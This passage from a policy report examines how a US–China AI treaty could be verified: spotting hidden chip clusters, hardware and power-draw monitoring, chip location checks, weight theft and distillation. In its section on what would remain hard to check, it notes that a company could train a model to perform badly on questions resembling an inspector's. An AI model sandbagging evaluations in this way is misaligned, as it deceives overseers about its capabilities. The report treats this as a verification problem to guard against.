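But a sales record identifies a buyer and may not show where the chip is now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, so if the middle estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power appears in neither. Customs records also would not cover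 chips made in China.

Public documents fill some gaps. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, found plans for far more Chinese computing power than official targets called for. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes how researchers also found purchases of American chips among thousands of documents published by China's military. But China could stop publishing such documents, and a secret project would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers.

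**Intercepted communications** would be less useful than they were for missiles. A training run does not have to send any signal outside the building, so a listener would have to catch people discussing it. But if an operator split the run between several sites, the sites would need to exchange a lot of data, and someone tapping the cables could notice the volume even without reading the contents.

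Human sources can explain what a building is for, which photographs rarely show. But recruiting them in China is dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned up to twenty CIA informants between 2010 and 2012.

Whistleblowers might come forward without being recruited. Wasil and colleagues suggest following the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report fraud between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, but a Chinese engineer would also need a safe way out of China.

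A forbidden run is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. If 500 people know and each has a 1-in-500 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. If only 50 know, it falls to about 10 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a project needs and how loyal they are.

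Network intrusion could provide the best evidence. Training logs record how many chips a run used and for how long, which is the information needed to tell whether the run exceeded a compute threshold. But the hackers would have to know which network to enter, and a careful government could leave false logs for them to find.

### How likely is detection, and how soon?

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much AI computing power China could hide under Plan A, the project's proposed agreement. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80 percent confidence range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both governments act competently, and that the United States finds no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents,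 as much as the largest data centre holds today.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, puts the result more hopefully, saying that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both figures depend heavily on judgement. The project's team says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain. American officials might also have strong suspicions long before they had unambiguous evidence.

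These estimates concern how many chips could go missing, but how soon anyone would find them also matters. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five sources each have an independent 30 percent chance per year of exposing a secret cluster. The chance that at least one exposes it within a year is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If the cluster takes two years to build, the chance of exposure before it opens is about 97 percent. During a 90-day training run alone, the chance is only about 36 percent.

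If the operator hid the cluster under a power plant, satellites, heat sensors and power records would all fail to reveal it. The two remaining sources would have a 76 percent chance of exposing it during construction and a 16 percent chance during the run. Spies therefore have the best chance of giving warning while a secret site is being built. There would be no such warning if a government used an existing commercial data centre for a forbidden run. Daley writes that discovering a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

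Requiring states to declare their AI hardware would make spies' job easier. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nuclear non-proliferation treaties require states to report the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Any undeclared store is therefore itself a violation. If an AI treaty required states to list every large cluster, a spy who found an unlisted one would not have to prove what its chips had been doing.

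### Reading the logs or copying the model?

An intruder who can read a laboratory's training logs may also be able to copy its model weights, since the same stolen password might give access to both. Logs are much smaller than weights, so a spy could take only the logs, but the laboratory would have no way of knowing that the spy intended to take nothing else.

A treaty that limited what models can do would make it harder to separate verification from theft, because spies might have to steal a model to test it. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission in April that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available for others to test, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A compute threshold is better in this respect, because counting operations doesn't require access to the model's weights.

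Intruders can also do damage. Around 2010 a malicious program called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Engineers who find foreign code in a data centre cannot safely wait to learn whether it is meant to count chips or destroy them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* pointed out in 2021 that research on new verification technology had focused almost entirely on the benefits of transparency and neglected such risks. The risks would be extreme if a state hacked a rival to check its compliance.

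### Why might good evidence stay secret?

A government that catches its rival cheating may not want to say how it knows. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the "disclosure dilemma". As Coe and Vaynman summarise it, revealing a violation can weaken other states' reasons to comply or make the next one harder to detect.

In 1927, Britain lost one of its best intelligence sources by using it publicly to show that the Soviet Union had broken an agreement. The two countries had promised in a trade agreement not to spread hostile propaganda, and ministers read out decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament as evidence that Moscow had done so. The Soviet Union then switched to a cipher that British codebreakers could not read.

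If the NSA learned of a banned Chinese training run from a hacked router and the US published the logs, China would know which router to replace. If the US withheld them, other governments would have to take its word. They have had little reason to do that since 2003, when American officials presented intercepted conversations to the UN as evidence of Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

Carnegie and Carson propose giving the intelligence confidentially to an international organisation, which can check it and then act on its own findings. The United States did this in February 1993, when it showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board demanded access, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so sharing the evidence solved only part of the problem.

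Secret evidence can also be wrong. In 1998 American analysts suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. Only a visit could settle whether the analysts were right, so an AI treaty would need some way to arrange such visits, even if intelligence agencies did most of the monitoring.

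### Could a treaty protect hacking?

A non-interference clause like the one from 1972 would protect only methods consistent with international law. Satellites qualified easily, since they stayed outside the other country's territory and both sides used them. Hacking is harder to classify because governments disagree about whether it violates sovereignty. The United States might claim that the clause protected a quiet intrusion into a Chinese cluster, while China might call it illegal. If Chinese hackers broke into an American laboratory's network, each government would be tempted to reverse its argument.

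Protecting hacking as a means of verification would also have the absurd result that ordinary security measures could violate the treaty. A laboratory might be interfering with verification by shutting out an intruder, or concealing evidence by encrypting its logs. No government is likely to accept a duty to leave laboratories open to hacking, since criminals could exploit the same security gaps as treaty monitors.

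Negotiators could instead list the methods they want to protect. Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments not to interfere with satellites and other remote sensors, like those in START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Treaties have even limited encryption. SALT II, signed in 1979, restricted encrypting missile test signals when doing so would impede verification, and START required the two sides to broadcast most of these signals and exchange recordings. An AI treaty could similarly forbid operators from covering cooling equipment, or require large sites to publish their power use.

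The clause would probably not cover hacking. Both governments would continue to hack each other, and to block and punish such hacking when they could.

### Would enforcement reach people's homes?

So far the search has been for industrial buildings. If a dangerous model needed only a few dozen chips, governments might have to search offices, universities and homes. *How to Catch a GPU* defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the cluster size below which a method stops working. It predicts that as clusters get smaller, searches for hidden ones will stop working before controls on new chips or known sites do.

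Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and new methods may let developers spread training across ordinary computers. Suppose the computing needed fell by two-thirds every year, roughly the pace Epoch AI has estimated for language models. Training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in a little over four years, too few for satellites to find reliably. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, which together use about as much electricity as a dozen American homes.

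In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered where such a trend could lead. He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would want to use one, and nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make it. Civilisation could survive only if governments stopped almost every attempt in advance, and one lax country would be enough to ruin the effort.

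Bostrom described an extreme solution in which everyone would have to wear a device with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He argued that if a technology let individuals destroy civilisation, such intrusive monitoring might be the lesser evil, so governments might want to be able to introduce it quickly. He did not propose building it now, and he acknowledged that it could help a tyranny entrench itself.

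The obvious objection is that such surveillance would threaten civil liberties, and governments have already misused much weaker tools. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police software in Xinjiang flagged people for reasons that included using too much electricity. A search for hidden chips would collect the same data. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in 2008 that a totalitarian world government with modern surveillance might never fall, which would itself be a catastrophe.

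False alarms would add to the harm. Suppose a million people own enough hardware to train a forbidden model and ten of them do so. A system that catches 99 percent of offenders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people.

American law would also restrict thermal surveillance inside the United States. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at the home of a man they suspected of growing marijuana under lamps. American agencies may therefore be freer to take thermal images of a data centre in Inner Mongolia than of a garage in Oregon. Businesses have less protection than homes, so the law would become a serious obstacle only when the search reached private homes.

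For AI, Bostrom's argument also requires that a model trained at home could cause a catastrophe even though defenders would have far stronger models. That might become true, but nobody has shown that it will. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that completely stopping the spread of dangerous training to cheap hardware could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". It instead proposes slowing the spread with milder measures and using the treaty's first decade or two to make advanced AI safe.

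Mass surveillance would also do little to reassure a rival. The US and Chinese governments could use it to watch their own citizens, but each would still need another way to find out what AI systems the other was training.

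## Can data centres be checked without exposing their secrets?

Checking data centres without exposing their secrets is probably possible, but it can't be done yet. Researchers have designed ways for a company to show, without revealing its models, that a declared data centre kept to a limit, and in 2026 they tested some of the parts. Nobody has joined those parts into a working system for a large cluster. The biggest obstacle is the monitoring equipment, because each government would suspect its rival of hiding something in it.

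### How would the check work?

Suppose the United States and China adopt the reference case with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An American company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and China wants to know whether the company has secretly carried out a large training run there. (Finding undeclared sites is a job for intelligence agencies.) The check has five steps.

1. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave the building. The count tells them how much computing the site can do.

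2. The company records what the chips run. Software on the chips, or devices on the cables between them, can log the programs, the data and regular snapshots of the model's weights.

3. The company sends the treaty's secretariat a hash of each record. A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the file. The secretariat learns almost nothing about the work, but the company can't substitute a false record later.

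4. The secretariat picks some of the hashes at random. The company delivers the matching records to a small cluster of computers that both governments trust, which repeats the work and compares the results.

5. The trusted cluster reports only whether the records were accurate and whether the site broke the limit.

The company must also show that the confirmed work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, inspectors do not need to know how each one was used.

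Random sampling keeps the fourth step cheap. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the secretariat checks *k* of them, its chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A secret run of 10²⁶ operations at a third of the chips' rated speed would use about 5 percent of this site's yearly computing. If the company disguised the run as other work, and each record covered the same amount of computing, about 5 percent of the records would be false. Checking 59 records would give a 95 percent chance of catching the company. At a site with 1.5 million chips, the same run would use about 0.3 percent of the yearly computing, so the secretariat would need about 1,000 checks for the same chance. These figures assume that repeating the work always exposes a false record.

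Even a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. Ten well-chosen questions about the size of a run could narrow it down to one of 1,024 possible ranges. The treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

### Which parts are ready?

Three long reports published by mid-2025 examine how to build such a system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of checks. The first three are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

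The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that companies will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty must also cover. It proposes installing monitoring hardware with a single narrow purpose in data centres, and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the results.

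In their review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart favour FlexHEG, a secure processor that engineers would attach to an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They also suggest limiting connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send answers to users but too slow for efficient training with other groups. Working alone at a third of their rated speed, 128 H100 chips would need about 37 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

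| | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | *Verification for International AI Governance* | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would detect | False claims about declared work, and undeclared work by thousands of chips over months | Breaches of rules on training or using AI in data centres, including small ones | Missing chips, and training runs above a threshold |
| What a rival would learn | Ideally only the result, though taps and sensors collect far more | Only the result, if the joint data centre stays secure | Chip numbers and site layouts from inspections; no program code from connection limits |
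| Available now | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | No adequate check on what data centres compute | Inspections, chip counts and cameras |
| Time needed for the rest | Depends on solving a list of research problems | A few years of serious effort; the report rates what five could achieve | Under two years for one version of FlexHEG; years for most other methods |

The timetables are expert judgements, and the Oxford one depends on major investment. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet, so governments in a hurry could start with inspections. But inspections reveal more than the methods that still need years of work, so a government that fears spying would want to wait for those methods.

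### What did the tests of 2026 find?

The fourth step of the check depends on repeating a computation exactly. Chips round off numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them, so two runs of the same computation may differ slightly. If a checker tolerates small differences, a cheat could hide something in them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that software could reproduce a language model's outputs exactly on several types of Nvidia chip, without using the original hardware. The method requires detailed information about the original computation, and it covers models in use, not models in training.

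Scher and Thiergart had thought it would probably be difficult to tell what a chip is doing from its electricity use if a government were determined to cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the method by clamping a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip did its declared work of reading prompts, generating answers and waiting. Software learned this pattern and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary answers, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work.

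The weak point was the recording of declared work, because the operator controls the chip while inspectors make the recording. Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm level. The software then missed all of the best-disguised hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Training run openly still set off the alarm, so inspectors who asked the company for such a test would have been wrongly reassured.

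Kimpson summarises two earlier studies that used software trained on examples to recognise AI training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reported 97 percent accuracy using a chip's current. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported 98 percent using readings from the chips themselves. Detection fell as low as 48 percent in the first study and 43 percent in the second against a diluted form of a low-compute training method that was not among the software's examples. Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98 percent with a second test. Kimpson did not test the diluted form, and he used one chip and a very small model, so his result may not hold for a cluster.

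Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. If the chips have time to run it, the limit is

hidden operations ≤ [(a − b) × D + E] ÷ c

- *D* is the number of declared operations.
- *a* and *b* are the most and the least energy that a declared operation might plausibly use.
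- *E* is the uncertainty about the energy that goes on everything else, such as cooling.
- *c* is the least energy that a hidden operation could use.

Suppose a company declares 10²⁶ operations, each of which might use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy, and can run hidden operations for 0.5 units each. If *E* is zero, it can run the declared operations at 0.8 units each and use the 0.2 units saved on each one to run up to 4 × 10²⁵ hidden operations.

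On Nvidia's older A100 chips, this method hid work equal to at least 41 percent of a chip's full capacity. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent in the most favourable case. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100s, about 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations a year could still go unnoticed, almost four times the threshold. Inspectors would therefore need other checks as well as power meters.

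Metering the whole building's power looks more promising. Chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), software that looked for this rhythm detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the software still detected at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way within a day.

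In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. If that held for a large model, an 18-day run on 100,000 chips would take 35 to 66 days. But the simulated run used about 90 percent of the computing equipment's peak power, and a run that took up a tenth of a busy site would be harder to detect. The researchers also had no measurements from a real data centre.

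### Who would build the equipment?

Security features inside the chips would give the most complete record, but each government would have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies. China would rely on Nvidia for evidence about American data centres, and the United States on Huawei for evidence about some Chinese ones. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed area that hides the data even from the machine's owner, and can provide evidence of which program ran. The versions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed did not work across several chips, so they could not provide this evidence for a frontier training run.

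A chip used to verify its own work may also have been sabotaged. A supplier could hide a malicious circuit in part of the design, or a factory could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing how the chip looks under a microscope. If inspectors found a hidden circuit after the chip was installed, a software update could not remove it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against such attacks. It recommends combining several, checking the most important chips most carefully, and having neutral organisations examine factories.

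Inspectors could avoid relying on the rival's chips by bringing their own sensors, but the host would then have a foreign device beside its most valuable computers. In earlier research cited by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, observers worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic field or its memory traffic. Kimpson's sensor took almost 200,000 readings a second. The building-wide detector needs only two, so it should reveal much less. Engineers would need to test how much it reveals before either government installed one.

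### Nvidia and the suspected back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip the company made for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

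Nvidia's chief security officer denied it, writing that the company's chips contain no back doors or kill switches and that adding them would help hackers. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing had another reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

But the worry had some basis in American politics. Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Nvidia then announced software that lets operators monitor their own chips, including their location. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* links the software to pressure from Washington over smuggling, and says it added to suspicion in Beijing.

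### American plans for location checks

The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. As drafted, it would let companies show where chips are through site inspections, signed statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The signal method relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to another device near the server.

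The American chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. The technology is probably feasible, but it is less clear how well it would resist tampering by a government. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the think tank CSIS objected that a draft did not explain how officials would confirm a location if users faked the signals or broke the chip's security. It also warned that badly designed rules could reduce foreign trust in American chips.

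Congress had not passed the act by 9 December 2026, but the House's final version of the annual defence bill included it, and lawmakers expected to vote within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Earlier versions differed in strength. A text that the House Rules Committee (2025) received would have required location checks on exported chips within a year of becoming law. Under an amendment from the Republican congressman Huizenga (2026), the Commerce Department would first study which methods would be reliable.

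These checks would enforce American export controls rather than verify a treaty. They would show where an exported chip is but not what it is running, and they would not cover Chinese chips or American data centres. They could even make a treaty harder. Foster plans another bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. If that became law, American chips could be controlled remotely, roughly as China's regulator alleged in 2025, and Beijing would have good reason to reject any evidence that depended on them.

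### Can rivals share equipment they don't trust?

Engineers have several ways to reduce the trust each side needs. The most ambitious is to design the equipment jointly so that neither government has to rely on the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway would hash everything that passed through and send only the hashes to the inspecting state.

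Each side would supply some of the gateway's parts and monitor the other side's through optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that copy a light signal. The company could confirm that only hashes went to the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered them. When the gateway needs a random number, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two so that neither side could control the result.

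The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself, and a company could still hide information in the wording of a chatbot's answers. Inspectors could limit this to about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) by repeating the computations behind the answers. This estimate builds on *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of such checks on models with up to 30 billion weights. Even with this limit, a company could smuggle 40 million bits a second out of a site with 200,000 busy chips, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition of the kind Cankaya demonstrated could prevent most of this leakage.

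Nobody has built the gateway. Its designers think a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, which is very little compared with the cost of a data centre.

Random selection helps show that a device matches its design. Suppose the inspecting state supplies 100 identical sensors. The host chooses 20 at random to take apart and installs some of the others. If the inspecting state had tampered with ten sensors, the host would have about a 90 percent chance of examining at least one of them. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 20 percent. The host must also be able to recognise the tampering, which is difficult in a modern chip.

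The argument for using simple, old hardware in inspections is that it is easier to trust. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an instrument for inspecting nuclear warheads around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early Apple computers. It has a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100 AI chip, so experts can examine all of it, and its makers could not have planned to sabotage an inspection decades later. A processor this old could record a power meter's readings twice a second, but it could not keep up with a data centre's network cable, which may carry 100 billion bits a second.

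A one-way data link protects the host by letting a sensor send out readings but not receive commands. The fibre has a transmitter at the sensor's end and only a receiver at the other, so hackers can't reach the sensor through that cable. The readings could still contain secrets, so the host would need to see and understand everything that left. The inspecting state also couldn't repair faulty software remotely and would have to send someone to the site.

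Even if all these methods worked, the trusted cluster would remain a tempting target because it would briefly hold the companies' secret programs, data and model weights. Guards from both countries could watch the building, and technicians could destroy its storage after each check, but one successful intrusion might expose more than years of ordinary inspections.

### What would remain hard to check?

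These methods work best when thousands of chips train one model for weeks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* excludes smaller projects, partly to protect privacy. If better algorithms made small clusters dangerous, inspectors would have to check those too, which would put more secrets at risk.

AI on mobile devices is even harder to check, especially in weapons. A military drone can carry its own model, and an inspector would have to examine the drone's computer to confirm which one it uses. The owner could load a different model as soon as the inspector left. The Oxford report rates the prospects of verifying rules on such weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work.

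Improvements made after training are a growing source of AI progress and may matter most. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected examples, uses so little computing that a company could spread it among ordinary work. The groups of 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart describe could not carry out a frontier training run, but they could easily handle fine-tuning. Other improvements involve no training. A company can give a model better tools or let it use more computing on each answer, and a power sensor would correctly show that the chips were only answering questions.

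Inspectors would have to test the finished model to measure the effect of such improvements. The trusted cluster could run agreed tests without giving either government the weights, and hashes could show that the company had submitted the model it uses. But Scher and Thiergart consider the science of these tests immature. A company could also train its model to do badly on questions that look like an inspector's.

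## How much would stolen models and hidden chips undermine a limit?

Stolen models and hidden chips could each badly undermine a limit. A state that copies a finished model needs no training run, and nobody has shown that an AI laboratory could keep out a leading intelligence service. Hidden chips are a slower route, since a secret cluster of 10,000 would need almost eight years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. But if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, the same cluster could start two years later and train an equally capable model in under a year.

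### What would a thief gain?

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights, put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, or how its layers fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that malicious actors could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

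How much theft damages a treaty depends on the kind of limit. The reference case permits declared runs above the threshold, so there would still be large models to steal. Theft would do less damage to a cap, because if every laboratory stays below 10²⁶ operations, theft only spreads models the treaty already allows. But a thief could keep training a stolen model, and two permitted runs could then add up to more than the cap. To prevent this, a treaty would have to count the operations used to train the starting weights as well as those the new owner added.

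### Could a laboratory keep out an intelligence service?

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort. The other three levels matter more for a treaty.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
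| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in most of their routine operations | 4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of the few operations they care about most | 8 | Weights that are not serving customers stay on a completely isolated network |

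A rival's best AI model could easily be one of those few priorities, so a laboratory would need SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching it was not yet possible and would probably take help from national security agencies.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defences could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. They also argued over limits on how fast data can leave. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than three years to copy out of a data centre. But the same connection could carry answers to only a few dozen users at a time, and raising the limit to serve more of them would also make theft faster.

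Newer assessments are not much more optimistic. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which laboratories and government partners helped develop, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and buying hardware. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude that laboratories face state threats that no single company can handle. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top priority.

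Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from the advice. Two also worked on the RAND report, so the assessments are not fully independent. But former officials share the concern, and told Congress in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

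Companies' public promises fall well short of SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, and others have made no public commitment. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

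### What have thieves taken so far?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case, as of December 2025, of anyone stealing a closed model's weights. Two models had leaked through people with permission to use them. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company shared it with approved researchers, and in 2024 a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral.

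Others have taken secrets that would help a rival train its own models. A hacker read internal discussions at OpenAI in 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Google's analysts reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026).

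No theft of model weights has been confirmed, but that is only mildly reassuring because a theft could go unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the hacking group Salt Typhoon spent about five years in phone networks before anyone exposed it.

### How does distillation differ from theft?

A company can imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, engineers ask a strong model many questions and train their own model on the answers. Laboratories often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a company distills a competitor's model against the terms of use. Unlike someone who steals the weights, the imitator gets only some of the original's abilities and still has to train a model.

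In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In comments later published with a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers replied that they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages they trained on might have included text written by AI.

The accusations grew in 2026, when Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

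In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of industrial-scale distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). China's embassy called the accusation an attack on the country's progress in AI, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman credited that progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the ministry did not address the charges against particular companies. As far as was publicly known, the companies had not addressed them either.

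The advisory is unusually detailed, but at least one detail cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The general accusation has better support. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. It describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones.

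Distillation weakens a compute threshold because a small training run can imitate a model that took an enormous one. A ban on distillation would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to distinguish questions asked to collect training data from millions of ordinary ones. Bessent has threatened sanctions against distillation campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", but the two governments would struggle to agree where that line is.

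### How many chips could a government hide?

A treaty would probably start from a list of each country's chips, and any chips left off it could be used in a secret cluster. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, and many of them probably do ordinary commercial work. Beijing could declare these chips, but it would first have to find them and admit they were there.

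American prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. At roughly $40,000 per chip, the first case covers about 4,000 chips and the second at most about 60,000. Together they would be at most about a tenth of Epoch AI's middle estimate.

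The United States could hide chips without smuggling them, by buying them from American companies for a classified project and leaving them off the list. It could also spread them across several buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding secret data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking known sites.

### How long would a secret run take?

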